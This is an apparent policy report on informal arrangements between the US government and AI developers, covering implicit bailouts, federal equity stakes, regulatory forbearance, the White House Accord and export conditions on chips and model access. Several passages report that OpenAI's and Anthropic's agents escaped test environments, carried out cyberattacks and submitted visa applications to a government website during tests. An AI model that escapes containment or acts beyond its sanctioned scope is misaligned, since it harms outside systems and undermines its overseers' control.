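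The expectation of a government rescue can lower borrowing costs even without a formal guarantee. Suppose a lender sees a 5% chance each year that a borrower will default, and expects to lose 60% of its money if that happens. It has to charge at least 3% a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. If it also sees a one-in-three chance that the government would step in and repay it in full, the expected loss falls to 2%, and competition between lenders should pass some of the saving on to the borrower. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Warren. One percentage point of interest on that sum is about $1 billion a year. If the government later carried out the rescue, taxpayers would bear the cost, although nobody had voted for a guarantee.

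A lender might expect the government to rescue an AI developer because its failure would harm other companies. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $300 billion with the cloud company Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. If it stopped paying, its suppliers would be left with debts and half-empty buildings. In her letter to the White House, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy and the government so that officials would have to help.

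She offered no direct evidence of such a plan, and a company that expects demand to grow quickly would sign many of the same contracts. But lenders respond to the size of the potential damage, so an implicit guarantee could arise whatever OpenAI intended.

The size of OpenAI's funding gap is also uncertain. Warren estimated it at up to $300 billion by comparing the $1.4 trillion of commitments with $1.1 trillion of projected revenue from 2028 to 2033. She left out revenue before 2028, which makes the gap look larger, but also left out salaries and other costs, which makes it look smaller.

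Sacks gave lenders a good reason to doubt that the government would rescue a failing developer. He said that the United States had at least five major frontier AI companies and that others would take the place of one that failed. This is a strong argument against rescuing a developer to preserve its models, but it is weaker where debts are concerned, because a rival could replace ChatGPT without repaying the money that data centre companies borrowed to serve OpenAI. The government might therefore let the developer fail but help the lenders or suppliers.

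The way officials talk about AI also makes the denial of a bailout less believable. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, wrote that if winning a race with China is existential, then public money and bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". An official can easily rule out a rescue in good times, but in a crisis would have to weigh that promise against the damage from letting the company fail.

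One could test whether lenders already believe in a rescue by comparing the interest rates that OpenAI's partners pay with those of equally indebted companies that have no link to AI. The reaction to Sacks's statement is only weak evidence. Tangermann wrote that the statement alarmed investors further, which would mean that some had hoped for federal help, but investors were already nervous about the industry's debts.

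### Federal shares in Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel

The second Trump administration has taken stakes in many private companies. A Wall Street Journal count found 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), and Mint republished it as *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The Council on Foreign Relations put the total spent at around $30 billion. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a similar count from the Cato Institute.

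Three of the deals show different ways the government can structure its interest. The terms below come from CBS News and the news site SAN.

| | What the government provided | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, chipmaker (August 2025) | $8.9 billion | Shares worth roughly 10% of the company, and a right to buy 5% more if Intel gives up majority control of its factories |
| MP Materials, rare-earth producer (July 2025) | $400 million | Preferred stock that can convert into ordinary shares, and a 10-year warrant, together an effective 15% |
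| U.S. Steel (2025) | Permission for its takeover by Nippon Steel | A golden share with a veto over decisions such as plant closures, but no economic stake |

The government paid for the Intel shares largely with money it had already promised. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for producing military chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get equity in exchange for such grants. That is reasonable for a new grant, but the government changed the terms of Intel's after awarding it.

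Intel also negotiated under pressure. Days before the deal, President Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested the 10% stake to Tan, who agreed. Intel received its money and kept its chief executive, but nothing public shows what would have happened if Tan had refused.

So far the shares have been profitable. Mint reported that they were worth as much as $61 billion before falling sharply to about $41 billion. The deals do badly on generality because the government negotiated each one separately, and there is no rule a similar company could use to predict whether it would get the same treatment. Analysts told the Journal that many of the structures rest on untested legal authority.

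### OpenAI's reported offer

On 2 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Its two unnamed sources described the talks as early conversations. Under the proposal, the other leading American developers would contribute the same share to a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. The plan might need an act of Congress, according to Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Many outlets repeated the story, but nearly all relied on the Financial Times.

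The idea of giving the government a stake predated OpenAI's restriction of GPT‑5.6 at the government's request, which came a week before the report. Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would hold AI-linked assets and pay the returns to citizens. President Trump had also called public ownership stakes "a beautiful thing". The events of June may explain why the talks became more urgent.

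No other developer has publicly agreed to take part. Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend", under which the government would tax AI companies and pay the money to Americans, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. On 25 November Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the OpenAI stake only as a proposal reported in July. There is no public sign that OpenAI and the government have agreed on anything.

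### What the stake would pay

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, and 5% of that is $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would distribute about $1.7 billion, or about $13 for each of the roughly 130 million American households.

A higher valuation would not raise the payment much. At $1 trillion, a figure Hindustan Times gave for OpenAI's planned stock market listing, each household would get about $15 a year. To pay every household $1,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $3.25 trillion. Companies contributing 5% each would have to be worth $65 trillion together.

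According to Warren, OpenAI expected to lose money until 2030, so until then the fund would have to sell shares to pay even the $13. Alaska's fund is also safer because it invests income from one industry across many, while the proposed fund would hold its wealth in a single industry.

That concentration would be an advantage if AI put many people out of work while making its developers very rich, because the fund would grow just when people needed it. It would still pay too little to replace anyone's wages unless the stakes were much larger. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the government 50% of the voting shares in major AI companies, but his bill had not received a committee hearing by July, SAN reported.

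OpenAI's existing shareholders would bear the cost of the gift. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in late 2025. If OpenAI issued new shares to the fund equal to 5% of the enlarged total, a stake of that size would shrink by a twentieth, a loss of about $11.5 billion for Microsoft. Shareholders who care only about money should agree if they expect to gain at least as much in return. The gain might come from public goodwill, a smoother listing, or avoiding a proposal like Sanders's. It might also come from gentler regulation, as critics fear.

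### Whether a shareholder regulates more gently

One argument for public ownership is that AI companies rely on public data, research and infrastructure, so the public should share in the returns. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, made this argument to Reuters. Supporters of the Intel deal add that taxpayers who carry part of the risk should get part of the gain.

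Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who opposes the stakes, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be neutral when it regulates companies and buys from them, but that owning part of a company gives it a reason to favour that company. Democrats in Congress have asked what prevents the stakes from influencing permits. DeHaven expects them to investigate after they take control of Congress in January 2027.

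Trilogy Metals, a company exploring for minerals in Alaska, is a useful test of critics' fear that the government will favor companies it partly owns. In October 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would buy 10% of Trilogy for $35.6 million. On the same day, President Trump approved a road across northern Alaska that would give the company access to its deposits. The approval fits the critics' fear, but Trump probably would have approved the road without the stake, since his first administration had done so in 2020, when the government owned none of the company. The stake let the government profit from the decision.

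The federal government would also have only a weak financial incentive to treat OpenAI leniently. It already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which gives it a larger interest in a profitable AI company than a 5% stake would. If a harsh order reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion, or $33 per household. An administration that saw a serious security threat would be unlikely to withhold the order to avoid that loss.

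A stake of only 5% weakens both arguments, because it would earn the public little money and give the government little financial reason to neglect its duties. A stake large enough to pay meaningful dividends would also create a serious conflict of interest.

A stake might also lead officials to favor some developers over others. Shares in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to prefer it to its competitors, whereas corporate tax does not, because it applies to every company. Altman's proposal reduces this problem by including all the leading developers, but creates another for companies outside the fund. For example, officials writing a rule on open models would know that free competing models could reduce the value of the public's shares.

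Officials' personal interests may matter more than the Treasury's. President Trump said in November 2026 that it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy into Nvidia, whose chip exports the government controls. According to CBS News, he holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. The White House says independent institutions manage his investments. A president with such holdings could gain far more from a decision that favoured the company than any household would from a public fund.

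Public ownership could also strengthen the belief that the government would rescue OpenAI. A government that had told all households they owned part of the company would find it harder to let it fail, even if each household's share was worth only about $330.

A government that owns part of a developer can also make demands of it. With a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel, officials could block a developer's decisions without issuing a public order that a court could review. Accounts of OpenAI's offer do not specify whether the fund would have votes or who would cast them. An independently managed fund without votes would give officials little control. If the Commerce Department held voting shares, it could use them to influence a developer's decisions while also deciding whether that developer's models need an export licence.

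## Regulatory forbearance and voluntary pledges

A government can also help a developer by declining to use one of its powers. This requires no public spending or contract, so it is harder for outsiders to detect than a subsidy or a share purchase.

An authority forbears when it has the legal power to act against a firm or industry and factual grounds to do so, but chooses not to. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can sue companies over deceptive claims. Suppose a developer advertises that its AI agents cannot leave their test environment, and the FTC obtains logs showing that they did. The FTC would be forbearing if it concluded from the logs that the claim was deceptive but took no action.

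Four other situations look the same from outside, because in each of them nothing happens to the company.

An authority may lack the power to act. CAISI can test a model and find it dangerous, but it cannot block the release, so a release after bad test results does not show that CAISI was lenient.

Regulatory forbearance leaves a rule in place but unenforced, whereas repeal removes it. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that made developers report on very large training runs, for example, officials could no longer demand those reports. Repeal is public and frees every company at once. Under forbearance, officials can start enforcing the rule whenever they like, which gives them leverage over a company.

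An agency may leave a large developer alone because it lacks investigators. One way to check is to look at its other cases from the same period. If it pursued smaller firms for lesser violations, a staff shortage does not explain the decision.

The agency's lawyers may also judge the case weak. If the agency has sued before on similar evidence, it probably did not think the new case unwinnable. Its internal memos would be better evidence of what it thought, but those rarely become public.

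Forbearance can be public and apply to more than one company. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a chip export rule that was still formally in place.

### Evidence that leniency was part of a bargain

Regulatory leniency counts as part of an informal arrangement only if the firm gave something in return. The best evidence is a document or sworn statement in which one side makes the leniency conditional on cooperation. American savings-bank regulators put such promises in writing in the 1980s, which is why the banks could later sue over them in the Winstar case.

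If no document shows that an authority held back in return for a firm's cooperation, inferring such an arrangement requires several facts together. The authority must have known of the violation, the firm must have cooperated before or while the authority held back, and a comparable firm that did not cooperate must have fared worse. Lack of staff or weak evidence must not explain the difference. Timing alone is not enough, because large developers deal with officials so often that some act of cooperation comes before almost any decision.

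Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department in June 2026 meets the documentary standard because Lutnick's letter tied the relief to the company's commitments. But the settlement was forbearance only if the department had the power it agreed not to use, which is doubtful where customers used the models remotely.

In a later incident that is harder to classify, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said that officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. Anthropic may have avoided a penalty by cooperating, or prosecutors may have had a weak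 case, since American law on computer intrusion generally requires intent and filling in a public form is very different from breaking into a system. No public evidence shows that any agency had grounds for a penalty and gave it up in return for the repairs.

### The FTC's old orders and its new inquiry

The Trump administration at first wanted the FTC to do less about AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that their legal theories did not unduly burden AI innovation. It also called for the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened innovation.

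In December 2025, the FTC reopened and set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose writing tool could produce customer reviews. The FTC had originally argued that the tool could flood the market with fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against bringing the case, had since become chairman, so the reversal looks more like a judgment that the case was weak than like forbearance. The FTC also acted publicly, and Rytr is not known to have offered anything in return.

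The wider review is difficult to assess from outside. An agency that drops an investigation may be sparing a company or may believe that its predecessors misread the law, and it usually does not publish the evidence. Keith (2026) recalls in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that in 2024 the FTC also studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That inquiry examined how such deals affect competition and accused nobody of breaking the law, so a failure to sue afterwards would not by itself be forbearance.

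By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The FTC opened its own investigation of frontier developers that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord the day before the confirmation, as Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

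On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands, each about 50 pages long, covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its stock market listing to investors.

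Two of the six signatories received subpoenas within about two weeks, which is strong evidence against the idea that developers signed the Accord in return for regulatory forbearance. But a subpoena is only a way to gather facts. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, and whether it forbears will depend on what it does if it finds one.

Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thought the FTC's demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The evidence is mixed. The FTC's spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them, and OpenAI had to produce the same kinds of documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed serious incidents, so it would be natural for the FTC to start with them. No subpoena to Google, Meta or xAI had been confirmed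 by then, but the absence of subpoenas would count as forbearance only if the FTC had grounds to act against those companies.

Ferguson's position complicates the inquiry. In September he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in harmful hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which works with the same companies to carry out the Accord. If the FTC dropped its case against a company because the company had hired an auditor under the Accord, it would be trading leniency for cooperation. The FTC could make this an ordinary settlement by publishing the terms and making them enforceable by the agency.

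### Federal action against state AI laws

Federal leniency is worth less to a developer if the states can still sue. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, they alleged that OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by marketing ChatGPT as safe. A developer seeking a dependable bargain with the federal government would therefore have reason to want state law preempted.

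The administration began trying to limit state AI laws before these suits. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state rules that he considered excessive, arguing that a patchwork of them would hold back the industry. Attorney General Pam Bondi created an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes her memo, which said the task force's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws that conflicted with the order's policy. At least 38 states had AI laws by then.

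Under the order, the Commerce Department evaluates state laws and refers those it considers too burdensome to the task force, which can challenge them in court. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Bondi's memo listed three grounds for a challenge: the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is otherwise illegal. State laws still bind companies until a judge accepts such a challenge.

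It is hard to argue that federal rules override state law where there are few federal rules. When Congress deregulated airlines, it expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. The order tries to get a similar result through lawsuits and executive coordination alone, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would create such a bar for AI, stopping states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

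The federal government is trying to remove someone else's power here, whereas forbearance would mean declining to use its own. The order offers the same relief to every AI company, whether or not the company has cooperated with officials, so it is weak evidence of a bargain with any one of them.

The campaign has not kept the states from acting. A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Illinois has required safety audits, and in October California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reported. In November the Justice Department set up another task force, this one to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police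 AI misuse*).

### The White House Accord

With few federal rules in place, the main federal statement of what developers owe the public is a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump posted it on Truth Social. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the accord, and co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

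Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and preventing it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
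4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the reports.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Biden administration had obtained a longer list of promises three years earlier. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that 15 companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
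|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven at first, 15 by September 2023, then Apple | Six |
| Main safety promise | Test models before release | Monitor models during development and use |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts help test models, and outsiders can report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Board's role | None specified | An independent committee oversees the process |
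| Other promises | Protect model weights, label AI-generated content, report on models' limits, study social risks | Meet regularly to set standards |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |
| Relation to law | Promises last until regulation covers the same issues | It may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time" |

The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments but places greater demands on a company's management. Its weakness is that an audit of controls does not test the model itself. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as intended even if the company had set itself a low standard.

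The choice of auditor also matters. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assessments and might gain from strict entry requirements, but the question is a good one, because AI auditors have no federal equivalent of the public board that oversees American accounting firms when they audit listed companies.

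President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord gives nobody a way to enforce them, but a breach could still have legal consequences if the company misled its customers about it. The FTC would have grounds for a deception case against a developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, although a promise to follow "best practices" is much harder to prove false.

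### Putting the Accord into practice

The pledge became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and the White House published some deadlines, which Reuters reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

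The White House did not name an auditor that day. The deadlines still make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask a company in January whom it has hired. It would be harder to find out what the auditor examined, because none of the deadlines is for publishing an audit.

Clayton has suggested that the government will want more than pledges. In October, according to MeriTalk, he told an interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that his task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Such a rule would give officials information they now receive only when a company chooses to share it or a victim complains. It would probably need a statute or an agency willing to interpret an existing power broadly.

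The companies' meetings on standards carry a legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to develop a product can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring noted that private plaintiffs had already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Justice Department and the FTC could tell the companies that they would not object to the meetings. If the meetings did break the law, this would be forbearance of considerable value to the signatories, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The Justice Department has a published procedure in which companies describe a plan and the department states whether it intends to challenge it. If the companies used that procedure, outsiders could at least read what they had asked for.

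### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

Supporters of pledges can point out that companies can start on them at once, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Hiring auditors and testing controls would also show which requirements work before they become law. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation.

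The 2023 commitments give this argument some support. About three months after they were made, President Biden built on them in an October executive order that turned the pledge partly into a rule, but the rule lasted less than 15 months. Congress had passed no general law on frontier safety when President Trump asked for new pledges in 2026.

Critics fear that a pledge gives politicians a reason not to legislate. Five days before the signing, 26 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress for a comprehensive regulatory framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).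 Since the administration also opposes many state laws, the Accord could substitute for both federal and state rules.

It had not had that effect by early December, when states were still suing and legislating and the FTC was still investigating. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the heads of both companies called again for tighter rules on 30 November. They may sincerely want tighter rules and still prefer a single federal law that overrides stricter state ones. The critics' case would be much stronger if members of Congress cited the Accord as their reason for voting against the FRONTIER Act, or if the administration cited it in court as a reason to strike down a state's audit requirement.

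## Conditions on foreign and allied customers

Foreign customers have less protection in these dealings than American ones. They don't elect the officials involved, and export law gives those officials wide power over what leaves the country. An allied-customer condition is a national security condition that decides which foreign governments, firms or persons may buy or use a product. The United States has attached such conditions to three things:

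- Advanced chips, which the Commerce Department controls through export licences. In return for licences, the government has asked for security controls, investment in the United States and, on sales to China, a share of the revenue.
- Data centres abroad, which often start from an agreement between governments, although the operator still needs licences for the chips. American officials have asked host countries to invest in American data centres and to keep the chips out of Chinese hands.
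- Access to models, which the government restricted by export order in June 2026 and later by asking developers to hold models back. In the later cases it mainly wanted time to test the models first.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to settle many of these questions in one published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. Besides its controls on model weights, the rule would have required a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Steptoe. Kharon, a trade-risk research company, described three tiers of countries: close allies could buy almost freely, adversaries were largely shut out, and most others, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, faced limits on quantity. The rule also created a process for authorising data centres abroad.

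Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the rule, and Mondaq reported considerable resistance from American allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. Its export control agency argued that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). The agency promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

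The government had said it would not enforce the rule but had not yet repealed it, and the text was still in the regulations when the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote about the announcement. Every exporter got the same relief without promising anything in return, so the decision was not a bargain with any company. But it made bargains with foreign governments more likely, because it opened up cooperation with countries that would have faced limits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. A government in the middle tier now had to negotiate how many chips its companies could buy, a number the rule would have set.

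### Chips and data centres in the Gulf

Two Gulf states were already negotiating. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and two days later he was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus. According to the White House, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, to prevent anyone from diverting the technology.

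Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of them would go to G42, an Emirati AI company.

The agreement did not by itself allow any chip exports, because older rules still required licences for exports to both countries. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The day before, the White House had announced that Saudi Arabia would raise its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

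If both figures count chips the same way, G42's authorisation covered about a third of the 100,000 a year that Reuters had reported for it. Licensing in batches lets officials check what happened to one shipment before they approve the next, and gives them repeated opportunities to ask for something.

The security conditions are easier to defend than the investment condition. Building a data centre in Texas keeps more of the world's computing power under American jurisdiction, which is a strategic aim, but it does not stop anyone from diverting chips in Abu Dhabi.

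### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The government has asked for money most directly on chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could have licences to sell its H20 chip there if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. In December he extended the approach to the H200 at a rate of 25%, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

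The H20 arrangement had little formal basis. The licences did not state the payment as a condition, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security official cited by Export Compliance Daily (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit* reports that Nvidia told investors it might be able to export without paying if the government did not put the policy into law, and warned that a requirement to pay could lead to litigation.

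Critics object on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and Lawfare argues that a percentage of sales is such a fee. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Heise's *AI Chips for China* explains that the Supreme Court has applied this ban to any tax that directly burdens the export process.

The government responded by sending the chips through the United States. It would collect the 25% when they arrived for a security review, before re-export to China, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump formally imposed the charge by proclamation on 14 January 2026.

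The charge is formally an import duty, which the Constitution allows. But the chips are imported only to be re-exported, so a court that considered the substance of the arrangement could still find that it is an export tax. The change gives the government a stronger defence against the claim that it is charging a licence fee, because the duty applies to the import rather than the licence application. Lawfare still called the arrangement illegal after the proclamation.

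Nvidia pays the charge, so it would have the clearest grounds to challenge it in court, but winning might cost it the licences.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected to the August arrangement on policy grounds, warning that it showed China and American allies that "national security principles are negotiable for the right fee". The payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to a Chinese buyer, and Tom's Hardware described the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. It is hard to see why national security requires a licence for chips that are safe to sell. This weakens a possible defence of the arrangement, that officials had judged the chips safe and were only taking part of the profit for the public.

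### The American AI Exports Program

The government also offers to help friendlier countries buy American technology. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it in October, according to Steptoe. Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages, which include everything a customer needs to run AI, and the government helps sell selected packages abroad.

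A standing, or "pre-set", consortium has to cover all five layers of the package, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explained:

1. computer hardware such as chips and servers, with storage, cloud services and networking;
2. data, including the systems that prepare and label it;
3. AI models;
4. security and cybersecurity measures;
5. applications for particular sectors.

The department also planned "on-demand" consortia, which would form around a specific foreign buyer's needs.

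The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). This rule applies to the sellers, so a country that buys a package gets a system without Chinese components, and American officials don't have to ask it for a commitment. The executive order behind the programme aims for worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models", as quoted by CyberScoop.

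Companies submitted 78 applications before the call closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Selected packages may get government advocacy, access to federal financing and faster review of export licences. The commerce secretary makes the final choice after consulting other agencies.

The programme is more transparent and more general than the Gulf deals, because the department published its criteria and invited any American-led consortium to apply. Much still depends on the commerce secretary, who picks the packages and whose department also decides on the export licences they need. The number of applications is strong evidence of American companies' interest in federal support, but it doesn't show whether foreign governments want to buy complete packages.

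### The European Union's wait for Mythos

A developer can give foreign users access to a model, or cut it off, from its own offices, whereas chips have to cross a border. Allied governments learned in 2026 how quickly such access could change.

Anthropic began offering its restricted models more widely abroad at the start of June. On June 1, the European Commission confirmed that it had held productive meetings with the company about "possible future access" for EU bodies (Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing.

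The offer was not yet an agreement. An ENISA spokesperson said that "the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). The two sides still had to work out how the agency would use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

The next day, Anthropic announced that the roughly 150 organisations joining Glasswing would come from more than 15 countries (Bellan, *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries*, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order shut out even people defending allied countries' computer systems. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), officials at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations, so an approved American company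 could again use it to look for flaws in its software, while a European company running the same software could not.

The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and at least some Glasswing members kept access to it, Techzine reported. ENISA did not benefit, because it had been invited but had not yet received access. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had still not led to "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

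ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. A European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (*Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, Bloomberg report in Business Standard, 2026).

The order was in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the Commission's statement and the confirmation of access, so it does not alone explain the delay. Business Standard describes months of wrangling between Anthropic and the EU over what kind of access ENISA would have, which the American restrictions complicated. Public evidence does not show how much of the delay after the order ended came from Washington and how much from Anthropic and the EU.

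The Commission had some power of its own, because from August it would be able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers. According to IAPP, a spokesperson had said that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once it had those powers. ENISA's access followed within weeks of those powers taking effect. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having taken the threat seriously, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" and is not known to have used its powers.

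OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do so. By September, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The agency had OpenAI's newest model but not Anthropic's, even though both companies were under the same American government, which suggests that the developers' choices mattered too.

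### Britain and the other Five Eyes countries

Britain started from a better position than the EU. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

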